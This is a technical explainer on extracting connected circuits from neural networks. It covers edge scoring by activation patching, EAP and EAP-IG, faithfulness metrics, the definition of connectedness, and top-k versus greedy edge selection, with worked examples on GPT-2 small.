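# Extracting connected circuits from neural networks: path-based and pruning-based methods

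## Networks as graphs and the scoring of their edges

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. One of its basic concepts is the circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for a single behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Researchers study circuits because whole networks are too large to examine connection by connection. If a few hundred connections reproduce a behaviour, a researcher can focus on those, provided that they perform the same computation as the full network.

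Extracting a circuit means describing the network as a graph, estimating how much each connection matters for the behaviour, and deciding which connections to keep. Researchers may keep the highest-scoring connections wherever they lie, remove connections from the full graph until the behaviour suffers, or build the circuit from unbroken paths between input and output. These rules can give different circuits for the same network, and some can leave pieces that connect to nothing.

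### Heads and neurons as nodes

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) defines a computation graph for any neural network. Its nodes are components of the network, and an edge runs from component *i* to component *j* if the output of *i* is part of the input to *j*. Values flow only forward, so the graph has no cycles. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the nodes and some of the edges. The definition doesn't specify what counts as a component, and that choice changes both the size and the shape of the graph.

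In language models the usual components are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). A transformer, the standard architecture for such models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through its layers. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another, while MLPs transform the information at each position separately. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains that heads and MLPs all read from these lists, which form a common "residual stream", and add their outputs to it without overwriting it. The stream at any depth is the sum of everything that earlier components added, so each node has an edge to every node in every later layer.

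Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, the language model that circuit researchers study most often. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Each head has three separate inputs from the stream (its query and key determine where it looks, its value what it copies), which makes 36 head inputs per layer. Those in the first layer can receive only the embedding of the text, those in the second layer the embedding and 13 earlier nodes, and so on, for a total of 31,320 edges. The MLPs, which also read the heads of their own layer, add 1,014. The output reads the embedding and all 156 heads and MLPs, which adds 157. With only one input per head, the same model would have 11,611 edges, so a circuit of "1% of the edges" is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers drew the graph.

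In a plain layered network, by contrast, each neuron feeds only the next layer. Twelve layers of 13 nodes have 1,859 edges if only neighbouring layers connect, and 11,154 if every node feeds all later layers. This difference matters when choosing edges, because a transformer head needs only two edges to be on a route through the model, one from the embedding and one to the output, whereas a route through a layered network has to cross every layer and is broken if any of its edges is missing.

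He and colleagues study graph neural networks, which take a graph such as a road map as input and repeatedly update each point from the points next to it. Each node of the computation graph is a single neuron, and each edge is a single weight. A model that computes shortest paths has 18,240 edges, and a larger one that handles seven algorithms has 99,712 in its central part. These models are close to the layered case because values pass from one small MLP to the next, with a short bypass through which each update also reads the point's own previous state. A complication specific to these networks is that the same neuron runs once for every point on the input graph, so He and colleagues keep one copy of each neuron in the computation graph and average its scores over the points. Researchers also divide language models into single neurons, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron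 Basis* (2026).

### Mary, John and the corrupted sentence

Scoring how much an edge matters requires a behaviour to measure. In the most familiar example, Wang and colleagues had GPT-2 small complete sentences built on one pattern, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which naturally ends with "Mary", the indirect object. A language model assigns every possible next token a number, its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them.

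Scoring the edges also requires a matched sentence that does not elicit the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. In their data, this lowers GPT-2 small's average logit difference from 3.80 on the clean inputs to 0.03 on the corrupted ones. The two sentences have the same length and grammar and differ only in that name, so any differences in the model's internal values between the two runs come from the name change.

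The choice of corruption partly defines the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that replacing one of the original names with a random name in the corrupted sentence tests the model's preference for the right name over a random one. That is narrower than the ability to produce the right name at all. A circuit found with one corruption may therefore omit parts that another corruption would reveal.

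Patching combines the two runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean sentence but, at a chosen edge, substitutes the value from the corrupted run. To test a whole circuit, one patches every edge outside it at once. In the formulation of Hanna and colleagues, the input to a node *v* becomes

input to *v* = Σ [ *i* · *z*ᵤ + (1 − *i*) · *z*′ᵤ ], summed over all edges (*u*, *v*),

where *i* is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest, *z*ᵤ is the output of node *u* in the current run, and *z*′ᵤ is its output in the corrupted run. With every edge in the circuit this is an ordinary clean run, and with none it is the corrupted run. The wording "in the current run" is important. A node inside the circuit may itself have received some corrupted inputs, and in that case it passes the damage on.

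Wang and colleagues used another substitute when they knocked out heads, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. They avoided setting outputs to zero because later parts of the model may rely on a nonzero average, and because zeroing gave noisy results.

Faithfulness expresses the outcome on a scale that allows comparison between tasks:

faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′).

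Here *m* is the circuit's performance, *b* the whole model's performance on clean inputs and *b*′ its performance on corrupted ones. With the averages above, a circuit that reaches a logit difference of 3.05 has a faithfulness of (3.05 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or about 0.80. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name, and a circuit without them can outperform the model. A logit difference of 4.55 would give a faithfulness of about 1.20, which is as far off as 0.80 for a circuit that is supposed to explain the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that values above 1 or below 0 complicate analysis, as does a denominator close to zero.

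### Three ways to score an edge

The most direct edge score patches one edge and records what happens. Let *L* be a loss, a number that rises as the behaviour gets worse; for the sentence about Mary and John it can be the logit difference with its sign reversed. In activation patching, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) set it out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the score is

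score(*u*, *v*) = | *L*(clean input, with edge (*u*, *v*) corrupted) − *L*(clean input) |.

This is a causal measurement, with no approximation in it, but it takes a separate run of the model for every edge.

Syed and colleagues proposed edge attribution patching (EAP) as a cheap substitute. It estimates all the edge effects together from the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each internal value. If *x* is the clean input and ∇ᵥ*L* the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of node *v*, then

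EAP score(*u*, *v*) = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · ∇ᵥ*L*(*x*).

The bracketed term is how much patching would change the edge's value, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with that value. Their product is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it would be exact if the loss were linear between the two values. A positive score marks an edge that helps the behaviour and a negative score marks one that hinders it, but many selection rules use only the magnitude.

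Because networks are nonlinear, the approximation can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with actual patching effects on a small model that completes Python documentation strings. The fit was weak (*R*² = 0.27), and EAP overstated the effects by a factor of about two. Overstating every effect by the same factor would be harmless, since it would not change the ranking of the edges. Giving an important edge a score near zero is a more serious error because it ranks that edge too low.

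A function from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how EAP can give an important edge a score of zero. The function is *f*(*a*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. As *a* rises from 0 to 1, *f* rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1. Suppose a behaviour has strength *f*(*a*) + 0.05*b*, where *a* and *b* are the values on two edges, both equal to 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the first edge lowers the strength from 1.1 to 0.1, while patching the second lowers it only to 1.0. But the gradient of *f* at *a* = 2 is zero, so EAP multiplies the first edge's change of 2 by 0 and gives that edge a score of 0.

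| Edge | Activation patching | EAP | EAP-IG, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (value *a*) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Second (value *b*) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If a circuit can have only one edge, choosing it by EAP score keeps the second edge and gives a faithfulness of 0.09, whereas keeping only the first edge would give 0.91.

The last column belongs to EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), with which Hanna and colleagues address this failure. Instead of taking the gradient only at the clean input, they take it at *T* points on the straight line from the corrupted input *x*′ to the clean input *x*, and average:

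EAP-IG score(*u*, *v*) = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · (1/*T*) Σ ∇ᵥ*L*(*x*′ + (*t*/*T*)(*x* − *x*′)), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*.

In the example, five steps put *a* at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4. Multiplying this by the movement of 2 gives a score of 0.8. More steps would bring the score closer to the true value of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues devised integrated gradients to measure the importance of input features such as pixels. They proved that with the exact integral, the attributions add up to the difference in output between the two inputs.

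In a real model, EAP-IG blends the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the words, and the network computes its internal values from each blend. A variant blends the internal values instead, which takes more computation. Both versions can use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the patched model's predictions depart from the original ones. EAP cannot use it because the divergence is at its minimum of zero before any patching, so its gradient is zero for every edge.

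EAP's weakness appears in real models as well as toy functions. When Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), EAP did not score the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP highly, although no circuit for the task was very faithful without it. EAP-IG and activation patching both ranked this edge highly. On each of six tasks, EAP-IG scores correlated with real patching effects at above 0.8, and more strongly than EAP scores did.

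EAP-IG's advantage over EAP in matching the ranking from activation patching was mainly among the top 50 or so edges. Over the full list, EAP's ranking agreed more closely with that of activation patching. The top edges are the ones that matter for finding circuits, since most edges have almost no effect and their order is unimportant. EAP-IG also seems to need little precision when integrating gradients between the clean and corrupted inputs. Five steps were enough, and averaging the gradients at the two inputs did about as well on all but one task.

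Even exact patching measures each edge while all the others stay intact, a limitation that refining the gradient cannot remove. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that begin to copy the correct name only when the heads that normally do so are knocked out. Patching one of the regular heads will understate its importance, since a backup partly replaces it. The effects of removing single edges therefore need not add up to the effect of removing many. Mueller and colleagues suggest this as one reason why circuits from exact patching were not always the best in their tests, though they also ran it on fewer examples because it takes more compute.

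### From scores to circuits

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on an open competition in circuit finding, describes the usual procedure as two stages, in which all the components are scored and then a subset is selected. Most research has gone into the scoring, but whether a circuit is connected depends on the selection, and a better gradient estimate does not ensure it. Some methods combine the two stages by scoring one edge and deciding whether to keep it before scoring the next, so that each score depends on earlier decisions.

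Comparing selection rules also requires a fair way to compare circuits of different sizes, since a larger circuit usually has an easier time being faithful. Mueller and colleagues answer this by judging a method on a whole series of circuits. Let *C*ₖ be the circuit that a method finds when it may keep at most a proportion *k* of the edges, and *f*(*C*ₖ) its faithfulness. Plotting *f* against *k* gives a curve, from which they derive two measures. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve,

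CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*,

and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1,

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*,

and 0 is best. In practice they test ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. So that circuits of nodes and circuits of edges can share one axis, they count a node as all of its outgoing edges.

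CPR rewards circuits for performing the task well, even better than the model does, while CMD rewards them for behaving like the model, including the parts of it that hurt performance. Mueller and colleagues therefore select edges by signed score when they compute CPR and by magnitude when they compute CMD. When activation patching is used to score the edges for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, selecting by signed score gives circuits that far overshoot the model's performance (a CPR of 2.30), and selecting by magnitude gives circuits that track the model almost exactly (a CMD of 0.02).

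*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components. Such a component gets a score of large magnitude and enters the circuit, which lowers faithfulness and worsens CMD. The objection has some force for small circuits, where harmful components may enter before the helpful ones that they offset. It has less force against CMD's aim of matching the full model, because the full model contains both kinds of component. Hanna and colleagues argue that heads which reduce performance belong in the circuit because they are a significant part of what the model does.

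A more practical difficulty is that both integrals give every percentage point of edges the same weight, so half of the horizontal axis belongs to circuits containing more than half of the model's edges. Random circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. A curve that stays at zero up to half of the edges and then rises in a straight line to 1 at the full model would have the same values. Now suppose that one method finds perfect circuits at every tested size up to 1% of the edges, another finds useless ones at those sizes, and the two agree at all larger sizes. Their CPRs would differ by less than 0.02. Yet Hanna and colleagues set out to find circuits of 1 to 2% of the edges, and a person can inspect only about a few hundred edges. The curve itself is therefore more informative than either area for comparing methods on small circuits.

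### Three meanings of pruning

Researchers in this field use "pruning" for operations that have little in common. In He and colleagues' experiments, pruning happens during training. Their shortest-path model learns under an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of its weights and drives unneeded ones towards zero. After about 1,000 passes through the training data, the model performs well on unfamiliar graphs and contains a working but large circuit. The ten weights that make up the final circuit do not suffice on their own until about pass 3,000. This kind of pruning changes the network itself rather than searching a fixed graph. Pruning to compress a model is related, since it aims to produce a smaller or faster network.

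Pruning for circuit discovery starts from the complete computation graph and removes edges that the behaviour does not need, without changing the trained weights. The best-known example is Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Atkinson and Prakash (2024) describe in their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, as iterative pruning based on activation patching. It works backwards from the output, patches each edge in turn, and deletes the edge if the behaviour changes by less than a set threshold. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which edges to remove. The term is used loosely even within circuit discovery. Syed and colleagues write of pruning the least important edges, but they sort the edges by score once and keep the highest-scoring ones, without any search.

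Once Hanna and colleagues have chosen their edges, they delete every node, except the embedding and the output, that has no incoming edge or no outgoing edge in the circuit. They delete the node's remaining edges with it, and repeat until no such node is left. They call this pruning too, but it doesn't involve judging importance. A head with no incoming edge in the circuit receives only corrupted values, which makes it equivalent to a head outside the circuit, and a head with no outgoing edge cannot affect the output. Such nodes arise because each edge is scored separately, so an edge into a head can score high enough to be kept even if no edge out of that head does.

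## What makes a circuit connected

Researchers differ on whether a circuit has to link the network's input to its output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) allows any subgraph of the computation graph. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) requires edges "that connect the input to the output", and Hanna and colleagues define a circuit similarly. A circuit with one complete path from input to output meets this requirement even if it also contains edges that are not on any such path in the circuit.

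A stricter definition excludes loose edges by calling a circuit connected only if every one of its nodes and edges lies on a complete path inside the circuit. A complete path is a directed path from a network input to a network output. In graph theory, by contrast, a graph is usually called connected if a path joins any two of its nodes, ignoring the direction of the edges.

The small graph below shows what the definition requires. It has an input *s*, two middle layers (*a* and *b*, then *c* and *d*) and an output *t*. Each node feeds only the next layer, and the edge scores are invented.

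| Step | Edges and their scores |
|---|---|
| Input to first layer | *s*→*a* 1, *s*→*b* 7 |
| First layer to second | *a*→*c* 9, *a*→*d* 2, *b*→*c* 3, *b*→*d* 4 |
| Second layer to output | *c*→*t* 6, *d*→*t* 8 |

There are four complete paths, one for each choice of *a* or *b* followed by *c* or *d*. The highest-scoring edge is *a*→*c*, but the only edge into *a* is *s*→*a*, which has the lowest score. Any connected circuit that contains *a*→*c* must therefore also contain *s*→*a*.

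Exact patching would rarely give such scores. Patching *s*→*a* corrupts everything *a* sends on, so it has the same effect as patching *a*→*c* and *a*→*d* together. That effect could be as small as 1 only if corrupting *a*→*d* undid most of the damage from corrupting *a*→*c*. Gradient estimates such as EAP produce this pattern more easily, because they can give an important edge a score near zero.

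### A condition on single nodes

A transformer has too many paths to check the definition on each one. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can enter one of 36 head inputs (three per head) or skip the heads, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. This makes 37 × 2 = 74 options per layer and 74¹², or about 2.7 × 10²², complete paths.

In a graph without cycles, we can check connectedness one node at a time. A node is parentless if it is not an input and has no incoming edge in the circuit, and childless if it is not an output and has no outgoing edge in the circuit. The circuit is connected exactly when it has no parentless or childless nodes.

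One direction follows directly from the definition. If a node lies on a complete path inside the circuit, it has an incoming edge in the circuit unless it is an input, and an outgoing edge unless it is an output.

For the other direction, suppose that a circuit has no parentless or childless nodes, and let *u*→*v* be any edge in it. If *u* is not an input, some edge in the circuit leads into it, so we can step back along that edge and repeat. This walk must end because the graph is finite and has no cycles, and it can end only at an input because every other node has an incoming edge. Likewise, a forward walk from *v* ends at an output. The two walks and the edge between them form a complete path. The same argument works for a single node, with both walks starting there.

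The proof fails if the graph has cycles. Two nodes that feed only each other both have a parent and a child, but neither is on a route from input to output.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) applies the node condition when selecting edges by integer linear programming, which searches for the set with the highest total score that satisfies a list of constraints. The graph has one source and one target. Every selected node except the source must have a selected incoming edge, and every selected node except the target must have a selected outgoing edge. By the proof above, these constraints put every selected edge on a complete path, so the program doesn't need to list any paths.

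### Finding the connected part of an edge set

Many selection rules return a set of edges that is not connected. Two sweeps through the set find the part that is:

1. Start from the inputs and follow the edges forward, marking every node reached.
2. Start from the outputs and follow the edges backward, marking every node reached.
3. Keep an edge *u*→*v* if the forward sweep reached *u* and the backward sweep reached *v*.

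An edge passes this test exactly when it lies on a complete path within the set. The result is therefore the union of all such paths, which is the largest connected circuit that the set contains. Each sweep examines each edge at most once, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

For the edges *s*→*a*, *a*→*d*, *d*→*t*, *b*→*c* and *c*→*t* from the example, the backward sweep reaches every node, but the forward sweep reaches only *a*, *d* and *t*. This removes *b*→*c* and *c*→*t* and leaves the path *s*→*a*→*d*→*t*.

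Hanna and colleagues' repeated deletion gives the same answer. It first removes *b*, which has no incoming edge. This leaves *c* with no incoming edge, so the next round removes *c*. The order of deletion doesn't matter, because the procedure never removes a node that lies on a complete path and stops only when no parentless or childless nodes are left.

One sweep is enough if the selection rule already ensures what the other sweep would. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) grow their circuits backwards from the output, so every node they add has a path to the output. They then remove any nodes that cannot be reached from an embedding. This cannot leave a remaining node childless, because if a node can be reached from an embedding, so can all of its children.

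The largest connected part may be empty. The edges *s*→*a*, *a*→*c* and *d*→*t* include one edge from every step of the example graph, but the forward sweep stops at *c* and the backward sweep stops at *d*, so clean-up removes all three. Clean-up has removed every edge from real circuits in this way, including some in Hanna and colleagues' experiments.

### What a parentless node sends on

Deleting a childless node never changes a circuit's output. The effect of deleting a parentless node depends on which values replace the edges outside the circuit.

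If the patched values come from the corrupted run, a node with no parents in the circuit has the same output as in that run. In the five-edge example, *b* therefore sends *c* the same value whether or not *b*→*c* is in the circuit. Node *c* then also receives only corrupted values, one from *b* and one through the patched edge *a*→*c*, so it sends *t* the same value whether or not *c*→*t* is in the circuit. Removing both edges doesn't change the output.

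Clean-up therefore does not change faithfulness under this kind of patching. If an edge set contains no complete path, the model produces the same output as in the corrupted run, and faithfulness is 0 no matter how high the edges' scores are. Loose edges count towards an edge budget but contribute nothing, so a circuit that needs every one of its edges has no loose edges.

The argument works whenever all the replacement values come from a single run of the model. It therefore covers one of Hadad and colleagues' stricter tests, in which a circuit must stay close to the model for every input in a continuous region that could supply the values outside the circuit. For each such input, a parentless node recomputes the value it had in the run on that input.

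Under zero or mean ablation, a parentless node sends the same value for every input, so it conveys nothing about the particular input, but deleting it can still change the result. Under zero ablation, every edge outside the circuit carries 0. A parentless node that computes ReLU(*x* + 1) then receives 0 and sends 1, but deleting its outgoing edge would replace that 1 with 0. Under mean ablation, each missing edge carries its average value over a set of inputs. Suppose that a node computes ReLU(*x*) and that *x* is −1 for half of the inputs and 1 for the other half. If the node is parentless, it receives the average input, 0, and sends 0. If its outgoing edge is deleted, that edge instead carries the node's average output, 0.5.

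Such constants can matter to a computation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every input, so the edge can be left out of the circuit if its value is replaced with one from another input. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the edge must then be included. A parentless node could similarly supply a useful constant. Deleting parentless nodes is therefore safe when the replacement values come from a corrupted run, but after zero or mean ablation researchers need to measure faithfulness again.

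### Several inputs and outputs

A connected circuit with more than one input and output can be in several pieces. For example, a path from input *s*₁ to output *t*₁ and another from *s*₂ to *t*₂ together satisfy the definition even if they share no nodes. He and colleagues build circuits from complete paths and state that the result is always a connected subgraph in which only model inputs have no parents and only model outputs have no children. The claim about parents and children always holds. The subgraph is also connected in the sense used here, but some of their networks perform several tasks in parallel, with separate outputs, and nothing in the construction prevents a circuit for two tasks from being in two pieces.

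The word "connected" needs care here because the definition allows a circuit to have separate pieces. This is not a defect, since a network may compute two outputs separately, and requiring a single piece would then add a link to the circuit that the network does not use. A circuit with only one input or only one output is always in one piece, because all complete paths meet there.

Researchers must also decide which nodes count as inputs and outputs. Haklay and colleagues give every component a separate node at each token position, which raises the number of edges in GPT-2 small from 32,491 to an average of about 593,000 for one version of the indirect-object task. Their graph therefore has an embedding and a set of logits at every position. Only the last position's logits determine the next word, so a path that ends at earlier logits cannot affect the behaviour and should not count as complete.

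Whether a node counts as connected also depends on which tokens are treated as inputs. When the corrupted sentence about Mary and John differs from the clean one only in the second "John", the embedding of "store" is the same in both. A node that the circuit links only to "store" therefore has the same output as in the corrupted run, just as a parentless node does. Treating only the altered tokens as inputs would remove such nodes.

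Merging the positions can also hide a gap. Suppose an edge into an MLP matters only at the second "John", and an edge out of the same MLP matters only at the final "to". An MLP processes each position separately, so what enters at "John" cannot leave the MLP at "to". But in a graph with one node per MLP, the two edges form an unbroken path.

### Two weak edges are enough

The definition is also very easy to satisfy in a transformer, since two edges are enough to connect any head or MLP, one from the embeddings and one to the logits, however low their scores. Connecting all 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small this way takes 312 edges, just under 1% of the total. The resulting connected circuit contains every component of the model and is the same for every task.

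Being connected is therefore weak evidence that an edge carries information about the task. Shi and colleagues assume this in their tests. They generate complete paths by random walks from the embeddings to the logits. To judge whether an edge in a circuit matters, they compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing an edge from a random path they have added. This comparison makes sense only if most complete paths contribute little to the behaviour.

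Shi and colleagues also join random paths into circuits, which are connected by construction, and compare their faithfulness with that of circuits found by hand. Two of the hand-found circuits come from GPT-2 small, one for the indirect-object task and one for completing a phrase such as "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Both were significantly more faithful than random connected circuits 90% of the size of the full model. Even so, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the year-completion circuit without making it less faithful.

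## Keeping the top-ranked edges

Top-k selection is the simplest way to turn edge scores into a circuit. It keeps the *k* highest-scoring edges, wherever they lie in the graph. Syed and colleagues used this rule when they introduced EAP in 2023, ranking edges by the magnitude of their scores. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) applies several circuit-discovery methods to networks that classify points by quadrant. For EAP and EAP-IG, it uses top-k selection and sets *k* to the number of edges ACDC keeps, which is between three and ten.

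The top *k* edges have the highest total score of any set of *k* edges. If the effects of patching different edges added up, they would also have the largest combined effect. Sorting the edges by score once is enough to get a circuit of every size, from one edge to the whole graph.

### Recovering circuits found by hand

Syed and colleagues tested the rule against three circuits that researchers had already found by hand. Two came from GPT-2 small, for the indirect-object and year-completion tasks, and the third came from the small model that completes Python documentation strings. For every possible *k*, they calculated the share of the hand-found circuit's edges that ranked in the top *k* and the share of all other edges that did. Plotting the first share against the second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a random edge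 from the hand-found circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it.

EAP had the largest area on both GPT-2 small tasks and the largest average over all three, but ACDC did better on documentation strings when it used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure changes in the output. Syed and colleagues were surprised that EAP did so well, because it only approximates the patching that ACDC carries out exactly. EAP also took much less computation, since it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of inputs.

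In the version of their paper published in 2024, Syed and colleagues report that edge scores on the indirect-object task had a standard deviation of 0.14 within the hand-found circuit and 0.008 outside it. Only six edges outside the circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25, so a large positive or negative score was a good sign that an edge belonged to the circuit.

However, the ROC curve counts edges one at a time, so it doesn't measure whether they form a connected circuit. A set could include 90% of a known circuit's edges and still lack every edge that links it to the input. When Hanna and colleagues counted nodes instead of edges, the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0. The equivalent circuit for year completion reached 51%. The hand-found indirect-object circuit also leaves out MLPs, so Hanna and colleagues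 had to exclude them when they repeated the comparison. As a result, the comparison for that task could not reveal a missing edge into an MLP.

Syed and colleagues acknowledged that circuits found by hand are imperfect, and that recovering them doesn't show how well a method works on tasks nobody yet understands. They recommended filtering edges with EAP and then running ACDC on the ones that remain, which improved recovery on documentation strings. The top-k edges then don't need to form a connected circuit, because ACDC will delete any loose edges.

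### The best edge arrives last

The example graph with input *s* and output *t* shows how top-k selection can leave no circuit after clean-up. The three highest-scoring edges, one from each step of the graph, are *a*→*c* (9), *d*→*t* (8) and *s*→*b* (7). No two of them share a node, so clean-up removes all three. Adding the fourth edge, *c*→*t* (6), connects *a*→*c* to the output, but no selected edge leads into *a*, so clean-up still removes every edge.

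The fifth edge, *b*→*d* (4), completes the path *s*→*b*→*d*→*t*. Clean-up keeps those three edges and removes *a*→*c* and *c*→*t*. A researcher who wants a connected circuit of three edges must therefore select the top five, and the result omits the edge with the highest score. Clean-up keeps that edge only when the circuit includes all eight edges, because it depends on *s*→*a*, which has the lowest score.

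Raising *k* until enough edges survive clean-up can produce a connected circuit of roughly the desired size, but the circuit may still lack some of the highest-scoring edges.

### Growing the circuit from the output

Hanna and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that ties each new edge to the part of the circuit already built. It works as follows:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the output node and no edges.
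2. List the candidates, which are all the edges outside the circuit that lead into a node already in it.
3. Add the candidate whose score has the largest magnitude.
4. If the node at the start of that edge is not yet in the circuit, add it too.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the circuit has *k* edges.

Hanna and colleagues liken the greedy rule to a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that maximizes instead of minimizing. Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest routes by adding up distances from a starting point, whereas the greedy rule compares candidate edges only by their own scores. In that respect it is closer to Prim's algorithm, which builds a tree by repeatedly attaching the best available edge.

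The algorithm never leaves a childless node, because it adds every node except the output together with an edge to a node already in the circuit. Following these edges forward always leads to the output, so each node has a path to it as soon as it enters.

There is no similar guarantee in the other direction. When a node enters the circuit, the edges into it become candidates, but the algorithm compares them with all the other candidates. If their scores are low, it may reach *k* edges without choosing any of them, leaving the node without parents. A single forward sweep from the inputs can then find the nodes to remove.

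The table compares the two rules on the example graph, with the number of edges that survive clean-up at each size.

| Edges selected | Added by top-k | Left | Added by backward greedy | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*→*c* (9) | 0 | *d*→*t* (8) | 0 |
| 2 | *d*→*t* (8) | 0 | *c*→*t* (6) | 0 |
| 3 | *s*→*b* (7) | 0 | *a*→*c* (9) | 0 |
| 4 | *c*→*t* (6) | 0 | *b*→*d* (4) | 0 |
| 5 | *b*→*d* (4) | 3 | *s*→*b* (7) | 3 |
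| 6 | *b*→*c* (3) | 5 | *b*→*c* (3) | 5 |
| 7 | *a*→*d* (2) | 5 | *a*→*d* (2) | 5 |
| 8 | *s*→*a* (1) | 8 | *s*→*a* (1) | 8 |

The greedy rule adds *b*→*d* (score 4) before *s*→*b* (score 7) because *s*→*b* is not a candidate until *b* is in the circuit. With four edges, every node has a path to the output, but none has a path from the input. From five edges onwards, the two rules select the same sets. The greedy rule has no advantage here because the weak link, *s*→*a*, is at the input end, and a search from the output reaches it only after choosing *a*→*c*.

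Hanna and colleagues note that the same procedure can run forwards from the input, which leaves no parentless nodes. This works much better on the example graph. The first three edges are *s*→*b*, *b*→*d* and *d*→*t*, which form a complete path, and *a*→*c* joins a connected circuit as the seventh edge. But the forward version can leave childless nodes. Its fourth edge is *b*→*c*, and *c* has no child until *c*→*t* is added. If the weak link were next to the output instead, the backward version would do better.

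### Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues used backward greedy selection in their main experiments because they found it gave more faithful circuits than top-k selection. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges for each of six tasks, and larger ones where these were not faithful enough. On subject–verb agreement, this method did not compensate for poor edge scores. Circuits built from EAP scores were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, and clean-up removed every edge from those with 100 and 200 edges.

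Removing loose edges from the 1,000-edge circuits left 807 edges for EAP, 916 for EAP-IG, and 970 for EAP-IG with Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss. Loose edges therefore made up 19%, 8% and 3% of the original circuits, respectively.

Hanna and colleagues attribute EAP's failure partly to the many parentless heads in its circuits. If a circuit is empty after 200 steps, the algorithm selected none of the 445 edges that leave the embeddings in GPT-2 small (432 to head inputs, 12 to MLPs and one to the output). Every node the algorithm selects already has a path to the output, so a single edge from the embeddings to any of those nodes would have completed a path from input to output.

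The most important of these edges leads to the first layer's MLP (MLP 0), which has only 13 incoming edges, from the embeddings and the 12 heads in its layer, but 408 outgoing ones, to nearly everything in the later layers. If a circuit includes none of the 13, MLP 0 passes on only corrupted values. Clean-up then removes all of MLP 0's outgoing edges, followed by any head or MLP left with no incoming edges. A low score on one edge can therefore disconnect a large part of a circuit.

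Unlike EAP-IG and activation patching, EAP does not rank the edge from the embeddings to MLP 0 highly, and only EAP's circuits collapsed. At around 250 edges, the EAP circuit shared more nodes and edges with the activation-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it was much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues think the missing edge is the likely reason.

EAP also seems to misestimate the effects of edges from the embeddings in other models. Syed and colleagues examined some of its worst estimates on documentation strings and found more cases, all involving these edges, although here EAP overstated the effects. They suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model, so the model's response to it is far from linear.

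Clean-up itself did not cause the loss of faithfulness, since the deleted edges carried only corrupted values.

### Better scores and larger circuits

The scores may have been at fault in this experiment, rather than top-k selection. Hanna and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They report that EAP's circuits had many parentless heads whether they used greedy search or kept every edge scoring above a threshold, but that changing the scores helped.

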